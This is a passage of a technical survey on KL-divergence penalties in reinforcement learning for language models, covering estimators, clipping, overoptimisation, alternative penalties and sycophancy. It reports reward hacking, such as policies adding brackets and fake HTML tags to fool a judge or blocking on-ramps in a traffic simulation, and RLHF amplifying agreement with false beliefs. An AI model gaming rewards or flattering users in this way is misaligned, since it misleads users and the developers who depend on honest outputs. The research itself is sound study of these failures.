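The corrections above give the right gradient for one token, taking the text before it as given, but a token also affects what comes later. If an answer switches language halfway through, the switch itself may add little to the penalty, while the text that follows is very improbable under the reference. The gradient of the full divergence therefore penalizes each token for the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of all the tokens from that point on. Putting k1 in the reward does this, whereas a penalty in the loss penalizes each token only for its own divergence.

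Researchers disagree about whether the later tokens should count. Zhang and Ba argue that they shouldn't in reasoning tasks, where answers are long and rewards reliable. Their evidence is that WARP, an earlier method that penalises whole answers, scored 10.6% on the search questions, while GRPO with a penalty on single tokens scored 34.8%. Both used a moving reference. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be due to the penalty.

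Yao and colleagues argue that the later tokens should count, but found that putting k1 in the reward made GRPO collapse at all three model sizes they tried, from 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. A difference in reward scaling may explain why this seems to contradict Shah and colleagues. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, and the methods that Shah and colleagues used do not. If the penalty is part of the reward, the division rescales it too. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, a small penalty grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 10 at $p = 0.01$.

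In the extreme case where every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $\beta$, so a $\beta$ of 0.0001 has the same effect on that group as a $\beta$ of 1.

Yao and colleagues therefore compute GRPO's scaled rewards without the penalty, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the answer. On all six tests of the 30-billion-parameter model, this beat the usual penalty in the loss, raising pass@16 on MATH500 from 90.2% to 96.1%. On a 4-billion-parameter model it did worse on four of the six, though two of the differences were tiny. A developer who wants to penalise whole answers can use this method, or can put k1 in the reward and stop dividing by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* already skips that division and subtracts only the group's average.

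### Clipping the log-ratio

A few answers with extreme log-ratios can dominate the estimated penalty, so some developers clip the log-ratio to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. In the two-token example with $\tau = 1$, the k1 value for token B changes from −1.61 to −1. The estimate varies less from sample to sample, but its average is 0.43 instead of 0.37, and more samples will not correct this bias.

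Tang and colleagues analyse this as a trade between bias and variance. With $n$ prompts, $K$ answers to each and rewards between 0 and 1, sampling error in the penalised reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,A, \qquad A = \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

Clipping adds an error of at most $\beta$ times the average amount by which the absolute log-ratios exceed $\tau$. The sum of the two is smallest when a fraction $2A$ of the answers lies beyond the threshold. With four answers to each prompt and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule clips about 14% of answers for 1,000 prompts and 4% for 10,000. The strength $\beta$ does not affect this fraction.

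The rule minimises an upper bound on the error in measuring one fixed policy, so the threshold it picks may not train the best policy. With fewer than about 20 prompts it sets $\tau$ to zero, which removes the penalty. Clipping also caps the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 10$, no answer can lose more than 0.5 in reward, however improbable it is under the reference. If the reward model overrates an improbable answer by more than that, the penalty won't stop the policy from moving to it. A developer who clips should record the share of answers that reach the threshold and treat a rise as a sign that the penalty has stopped working.

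### Checking the code

The two-token example is a good test of the gradient. Language models usually represent probabilities by scores called logits. The derivative with respect to the difference between the two logits is the value in the table multiplied by 0.9 × 0.1. With a correct reverse KL penalty, this derivative should average 0.20 over many samples. An average of 0.40 means the code is applying forward KL, zero means it is applying no penalty, and a negative number means the penalty is pushing the policy away from the reference.

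A similar test works on the full model. The developer starts from a version that has clearly moved away from the reference, sets every reward to zero and trains with the penalty alone. If the penalty is set up correctly, the policy should move back towards the reference. With k1 in the loss it will only drift randomly, and with k3 in the reward it may move further away.

At the start of normal training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so all log-ratios should be zero. If any aren't, the two sets of probabilities probably come from different software or different sampling settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* warns that programs built to generate answers quickly can differ in their details from those used for training.

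Later on, the averages of k1 and k3 should stay close to each other, because $u$ averages 1 when the samples come from the current policy. A lasting gap suggests that the answers come from an outdated copy of the policy, or that the sampler leaves out improbable tokens. This check doesn't test whether the gradient is correct, since k1 and k3 have the right average even when they are in the wrong place.

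The developer also needs to know whether the code sums the penalty over an answer's tokens or averages it. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total KL of 10 nats. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.5 if the code sums and 0.001 if it averages, so a $\beta$ copied from another project may be wrong by a factor of 500.

The names of settings can also be misleading. In VeRL, a widely used training library, the option called "kl" selects k1, and a separate option puts the penalty in the reward. In OpenRLHF, according to Shah and colleagues, the developer has to select k1 and leave the KL loss option off. Prime-RL, another library, seems to have removed its KL loss term, so a project that upgrades could lose its penalty.

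## When the reward is learned: what a KL penalty prevents and what it misses

A policy trained with a correctly set up KL penalty can still be bad, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on whether the reward model scores the policy's new answers accurately. The penalty helps when the reward model's errors grow with that distance, but helps much less with other kinds of error.

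### Noise that the penalty cannot filter

In the earlier tilting example, the proxy reward equals the true value plus an independent error, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_x^2$. If both are normal, the ratio of the gain in true value to the gain in error is $\sigma_v^2/\sigma_x^2$ at every $\beta$, so a KL penalty can't filter out the error.

The noise also reduces the true gain at a given KL divergence. The divergence is $(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_x^2)/(2\beta^2)$, so with both variances equal to 1, a divergence of 2 nats gives a true gain of 1.41. An error-free reward model would give a gain of 2 at the same divergence, and only a better reward model can recover the difference.

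Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a matching result for single answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If an answer's proxy reward is 1 above average, its expected true reward is $\sigma_v^2/(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_x^2)$ above average. In this model, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward. In their experiments, the true reward eventually fell while the proxy kept rising, so independent normal noise can't fully explain the results.

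### Errors that grow with distance

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of a different kind of error. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths the reference usually writes, and the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Let $z$ be an answer's length, in standard deviations from the reference's average, and suppose $z$ is normally distributed under the reference. Let the proxy reward be $z$ and the true value $z - z^2/4$. Maximizing the proxy with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ moves the average of $z$ from 0 to $1/\beta$.

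| β | KL from reference (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | −1.25 |

Here the true value peaks at a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.5$, and below $\beta = 0.25$ the policy is worse than the reference. The reward model would still pass a check on the reference's own answers, where its correlation with the true value is 0.94.

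If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain in this example is $d(1.41 - 0.5d)$. Gao and colleagues found a curve of the same form, $d(a - bd)$, when they drew many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. For reinforcement learning, $d(a - b\log d)$ fitted better. In both cases, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls as $d$ grows.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measured the true reward cheaply by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons for training and testing smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores were then used to train GPT-3-style language models. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy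 gained less from training than a smaller one, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the true reward depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher true reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the true reward as early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

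If that holds, a developer who can measure true performance during training could stop at the peak and omit the penalty. The penalty is more useful when true performance is impractical to measure often. But it stops the policy at a distance set by $\beta$, which may be before or past the peak.

### Penalising steep gradients

Newer experiments found a benefit beyond early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stopped every run on one task at its best point, and the KL penalty still helped. They also tested an alternative called gradient regularisation, which maximises

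$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2.$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ contains the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. It has no reference policy, so it does not limit how far the policy can move.

The idea is that reward models often go wrong at sharp peaks. For example, a few extra brackets may raise an answer's score a lot without improving it. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flatter regions. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy in a flat region rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, the reward model must have scored at least one answer in any such pair wrongly.

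Ackermann and colleagues formalize this as a lower bound on the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but 10% of the policy's answer pairs consist of similar answers whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2. The loss is then at least 0.013 above its minimum. This is small, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The proof also assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, which is not true of text.

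The method adds little time to training. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate the slope of the penalty. In one set of runs, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

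The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers to general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1-Nano. The GSM8K figures are the percentage of school mathematics problems answered correctly. The "judge" for GSM8K is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that is given the correct answer and outputs a score from 1 to 5.

| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
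|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

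The evidence for a penalty was strongest when a learned judge supplied the reward. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, and the KL penalty prevented this collapse. In the runs with the smaller model, the policy learned to raise its score with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. A rule-based reward had much less error to exploit, and with the same kind of penalty the smaller model did 8 points worse.

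Even the rule could still be exploited somewhat, because it also gave points for correct formatting. The unpenalised model concentrated on the format, which is easier to learn than the mathematics. On the harder MATH problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy from 46.3% to 54.8%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 57.6%. Without gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 steps, while accuracy on the easiest group kept improving.

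Gradient regularisation was best in every row of the table, with every method's strength tuned for AlpacaFarm. But the models are small, and Ackermann and colleagues report repeated runs only for AlpacaFarm at 1.5 billion parameters and GSM8K at 0.5 billion. The method also doesn't help when the reward model is wrong over a wide, flat region, for example because it scores all confident answers too highly. And a small gradient doesn't prove that the reward model is right, since a policy that always gives the same answer has a gradient of zero, however bad the answer is.

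### Why resetting the reference can help

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. In theory, resets achieve nothing that a smaller penalty wouldn't. After one round of training, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the reference, the next round gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$, so five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ should match a single round at 0.1.

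The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL penalty strength tested matched the true reward that resets achieved. Resets also raised the win rate by 8 points for a larger Pythia model and by 16 points for the smallest Qwen model, but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them).

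Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path that training takes. In each round of one Pythia run, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. As training continued after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank again and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next round could then start from a policy on which the reward model was more reliable. In theory, a weaker penalty moves the policy just as far, but without these plateaus.

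The evidence for this explanation is mostly a correlation within that run. Resets also need many more training steps, and they didn't always help. On AlpacaFarm, they scored 27.1% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 49.2% with the 3-billion-parameter one, both below the ordinary KL penalty. They made little difference when combined with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Like a moving average, resets remove the limit on how far the policy can go, so a developer who uses them needs some other check on the true reward.

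### Rare answers with enormous errors

For some errors in the learned reward, no KL penalty is strong enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. With such a reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

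Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for $t \ge 1$. The rewards above $t$ then average $2t$. If the policy raises the probability of those answers to $1/t$, the average proxy reward rises by about $\frac{1}{t}\times 2t = 2$. The KL divergence is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{1/t^2} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-1/t}{1-1/t^2}.$$

At $t = 100$ this is 0.036 nats. At $t = 10{,}000$ it is 0.0008, so $\beta$ would have to exceed about 2,400 to cancel the gain, and a larger $t$ would make that penalty too weak as well. If the huge rewards come from errors, the true value hardly improves, because the policy has changed only one answer in 10,000, though those few answers could still be terrible.

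When the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, the result is much better. For a true value $v$ and an error $x$, the tilting factor is $e^{v/\beta}\,e^{x/\beta}$, so the true value shifts as though there were no errors. If the true value has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. (Strictly, the tails must be thinner than exponential for the ideal policy to exist at every $\beta$.)

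Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and they also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most cases, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

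They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, but its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats because the input is so improbable. For these models, the KL penalty would easily prevent that kind of exploitation. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

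A designer can also cap the reward, which removes heavy tails. This is reasonable if extreme scores are usually mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to limit the size of a very large loss.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough if they depend on the true value. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers perfectly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4 to the rest. Kwa and colleagues show that if we keep only answers with very high proxy rewards, their average true value returns to zero, because the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors. A KL-penalised policy does a little better, but its average true value stays below 1 at every $\beta$. Without the noise, it would be $1/\beta$.

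### Weak protection where data are scarce

An ordinary error in the reward model can also do damage if it affects an answer the reference rarely gives. Suppose the reference gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two other answers 0.5% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the remaining 49% of its answers are worthless. About 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons contain neither rare answer. A reward model trained on one of these datasets could rank the two rare answers in the wrong order and fit the data just as well.

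This example comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-1\Big).$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $(r-\nu)/\beta$, or by zero if that is negative, where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as the reference does. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the limit is about 22,000 times. The table shows what happens when the reward model has swapped the two rare answers.

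| β | KL: probability of the overrated answer | KL: true value | Chi-squared: probability of the overrated answer | Chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 6% | 0.47 |

The reference has a true value of about 0.26. A developer who chose $\beta = 0.2$ would do fairly well with either penalty, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the KL policy is worse than the reference. The chi-squared penalty is more cautious, so it gains less when the reward model is right about the rare answer. In that case, at $\beta = 0.1$, the chi-squared policy has a true value of only 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the KL policy.

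The chi-squared divergence fits this problem because it limits how badly a reward model's accuracy can carry over to a new policy. Let $x(a)$ be the reward model's error on answer $a$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,|x(a)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,x(a)^2}.$$

The second factor on the right is the typical error on the reference's answers, which can be small if the comparisons were between answers from the reference. The first factor is how much a policy can magnify that error. A policy that always gives one of the rare answers can make the error 14 times as large, although its KL divergence from the reference is only 5.3 nats.

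Huang and colleagues build this into DPO by replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which combines the two penalties. They prove that the number of comparisons their method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it has to match, whereas the number DPO needs depends on how well the data cover every policy that training could choose. The constant in their guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the guarantee is better evidence for the form of the penalty than for any particular sample size.

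They tested the method on summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The best results of the two methods differ by less than the margin of error. The chi-squared version also penalizes more strongly at the same $\beta$, so part of its lead comes from staying closer to the reference. Its main advantage here is that a badly chosen $\beta$ or too much training does less harm, which helps developers who can't do many trial runs.

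### Small changes that add up

In a long task, a policy can stay close to the reference in each decision and still end up in very different situations. Suppose a reference policy gives a diabetic patient the lower of two insulin doses half the time, and the learned policy does so 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per decision. But over 100 decisions, the patient gets 60 low doses on average instead of 50, a difference of two standard deviations.

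Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise the difference between the learned policy and the reference policy in the situations they encounter and the actions they take. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the reference policy's experience. They prove that a learned policy improves on the reference policy whenever its gain in proxy reward is large enough compared with the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' experiences. The required gain is smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

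They tested this on five tasks where training on the proxy alone does serious harm. In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and the policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could move freely. In the insulin task, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Watering tomatoes |
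|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

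Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, penalising only divergence from the reference policy's actions gave no meaningful improvement over that policy. Also penalising divergence in the situations the policy reached cut losses on the insulin task by about a third, whichever divergence measure was used, so what the penalty covered mattered more there than its formula. On the tomato task, the formula mattered too.

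For the language model, the two approaches are identical because each task is a single answer. They would differ for an agent that uses tools or talks with a user over many turns. Chi-squared beat KL on the language model by less than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, and a developer wouldn't normally have the true reward.

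The method needs a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy encounters each situation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network had too little training in the original method, so the policy still reached situations that the reference never encountered. Training it longer reduced this in some tasks. They also changed the objective. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward, $g$ the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ the divergence between the two policies' experiences (without the factor of one half). Their method maximises

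$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This is the policy's gain under the worst true reward whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$. It is positive exactly when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, which is also the condition in the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. The two methods therefore guarantee an improvement for the same policies, but can rank those policies differently. In tests on the same tasks, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the old one, as expected since it optimises them, and was competitive on the true reward. The developer must also supply $\rho$, and can only estimate it roughly without access to the true reward.

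### Bias in the comparisons

All the penalties so far rely on the reference's ordinary answers being safe, so they do little against a bias that affects those answers too. One such bias is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If the people who compare answers prefer agreement, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and more comparisons from the same people will only make it match their preference more accurately.

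Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what a KL-penalised policy does with such a reward model. Let $p$ be the reference's probability of agreeing with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. Training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

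Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one. If the reference agrees 30% of the time, the policy agrees 34% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference agrees only 1% of the time, those rates fall to 1.2% and 7%. A KL penalty limits the shift toward agreement but doesn't reverse it, and it works best when the reference already consistently gives the right answer.

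When scores vary within each group, weakening the penalty can change whether the policy agrees more or less often than the reference. Suppose 99% of the reference's agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 2, while every correcting answer scores 0.2. Correcting answers have the higher average score, but the averages alone don't determine which way the policy shifts. At $\beta = 1$, it agrees less often than the reference. At $\beta = 0.25$, its odds of agreeing are 14 times the reference's, because the weaker penalty lets it put much more probability on the few agreeing answers that score 2.

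Shapira and colleagues measured public reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user, using questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded objection. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The model was told which kind of answer to write, so these answers may differ from those it would give without that instruction.

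The averages did predict the results of a second test, which used the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The right amount is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.2, it is 0.2 at every $\beta$. They prove that the corrected policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected policy among those that agree no more often than the reference.

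The correction requires a program that can detect both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. The policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes as well, for example by endorsing a false belief by omission. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, so its effect on the rest of the model's behaviour is unknown.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Even unbiased comparisons can lead to a policy that ignores a minority. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward that is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than B's. If the reference policy chooses each answer half the time, the tilted policy's odds of choosing A over B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

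| β | Probability of A, reference 50–50 | Probability of A, reference 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% |

Researchers call this preference collapse. The policy matches people's preferences only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference treats the answers equally. If the reference leans towards A, even $\beta = 1$ exaggerates the majority. Methods that discount surprising labels make the collapse worse. In the earlier example, R3M at its stronger setting turned the 60–40 split into 80–20. Training on that reward model at $\beta = 0.5$, with an even reference, would make the policy choose A 94% of the time.

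The policy collapses because training maximises average reward. If the policy can't tell users apart, always giving A pleases 60% of them, while giving A and B in proportion to their support pleases only 52%. A stronger penalty would keep B in use, but it would also hold back every improvement that people agree on. To serve both groups, a developer has to give the policy information about which kind of answer each user prefers, and train it on a reward that depends on that preference.

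## When the reward can be checked: what a KL penalty costs

A checkable reward removes much of the reason for a KL penalty. The Bayesian reading gave a strength of $\beta = \sigma^2/\delta$, the noise in the estimated rewards divided by the expected difference between actions. A rule always gives the same score to the same answer, so $\sigma^2$ is close to zero, and so is the recommended $\beta$. A penalty may still keep the model's answers varied and protect skills the model had before training.

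### Why developers weaken the penalty

DeepSeek's experience fits this reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by type of task, and that mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. DeepSeek trained the model on all types of task in a single stage. For reasoning and agent tasks, it used rules that check the outcome, plus rewards for brevity and for staying in one language. For general tasks, it used a language model as the judge, with separate criteria for each prompt. The report gives no figures for the different strengths, so we can't tell how much mathematics gained.

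*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two 2025 papers that go further and recommend dropping the KL penalty, on the grounds that it is too conservative for models that reason at length. The GSM8K results in the previous section are consistent with this recommendation, since the penalty helped the smaller model when a learned judge gave the reward but hurt it when a rule did.

Without the penalty, GRPO still limits each update, and DeepSeek's version also ignores a wrong answer if the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated it. Like a moving reference, these limits control how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from where it started.

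A second reason to weaken the penalty is that the reference may be poor at the task. The table shows how often the best policy would be right, according to the tilting formula, on a problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Reference is right | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of the time | 22% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
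| 0.01% of the time | 0.3% | 69% | over 99.9% |

A strong penalty greatly reduces the best policy's accuracy on problems that the reference rarely solves. At $\beta = 0.01$ or below, the best policy loses almost no accuracy, even in the hardest row. If such a weak penalty lowers accuracy in an experiment, the cause is probably the path that training takes, or chance.

Removing the penalty also doesn't fix a weak reference. A model that is right 0.01% of the time produces a right answer in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight. In the other groups every answer scores 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them at any $\beta$.

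### What a small accuracy gap can show

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of very weak penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it with a variant of GRPO that punishes wrong answers more than it rewards right ones. The method scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, subtracts the group's average, divides by a number that is at least 2, and then subtracts another 1 from the score of every wrong answer. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +0.7 and each wrong one about −1.2. GRPO would give them +1.7 and −0.6.

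Lowering a wrong answer's probability leaves more for all the others, including right answers the model rarely gives. Rewarding a right answer takes probability away from the other right answers too. Xu and colleagues therefore expected their method to depend less on a KL penalty than GRPO does. The table gives accuracy with one attempt and with 256 (pass@256).

| Test | Single attempt, β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 | Pass@256, β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
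|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 38.0% | 37.4% | 75.3% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 29.2% | 28.5% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

Single-attempt accuracy falls as the penalty rises on all five tests, but the differences are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the highest and lowest scores differ by about half a problem. The table has no error bars, and the five results aren't independent because they come from the same trained models, so one lucky run at $\beta = 0$ could raise all five scores. Changing another setting, which controls how strongly the method rewards right answers, moved the MATH score by up to 1.6 points, more than the 0.9-point difference between the smallest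 and largest $\beta$.

The unpenalised model also got noticeably worse when training continued for hundreds of steps, so its lead depends on stopping in time.

The penalty also confounds the paper's main comparison, because Xu and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty of 0.005 and their own method without one. GRPO scored 76.2% on MATH, 37.5% on Olympiad and 28.4% on AIME 2024. With a penalty of only 0.001, the new method scored 76.3%, 37.4% and 28.5%. Its entire lead in single-attempt accuracy on these tests could therefore come from dropping the penalty. Running GRPO at $\beta = 0$ would show whether it does.

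The penalty did little for variety either. Pass@256 doesn't rise with $\beta$, though it should if the penalty preserves more ways of solving problems. With GRPO, which used a stronger penalty, pass@256 on MATH still fell to 94.7%, from 96.7% for the untrained model. The new method scored 96.6% without any penalty. In these experiments, how the algorithm weighted right and wrong answers seems to have mattered more for variety than the KL penalty did.

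### When a penalty preserves variety

A model that always gives the same right answer earns the full reward, but variety is still useful. A user may not like the first answer, and a developer who can check answers can sample many and keep one that works.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a model loses this variety during training. A small language model has to find a path between two points in a network. The path can represent a plan, such as the moves that turn one arrangement of toy blocks into another. The model first learns from example paths. It then generates its own paths and receives a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

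They prove that without a penalty, expected variety keeps falling even after every path is valid. Suppose two next steps are equally good and the model takes each half the time. Each time it samples one, the reward makes that step more probable. These changes cancel on average, but in any single run the model will by chance sample one step more than the other. Once the other step has become rare, the model seldom samples it and so seldom reinforces it.

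The proof uses raw rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes no update when every answer in a group is right, and this drift stops. The model can still lose variety earlier, while its groups contain both right and wrong answers.

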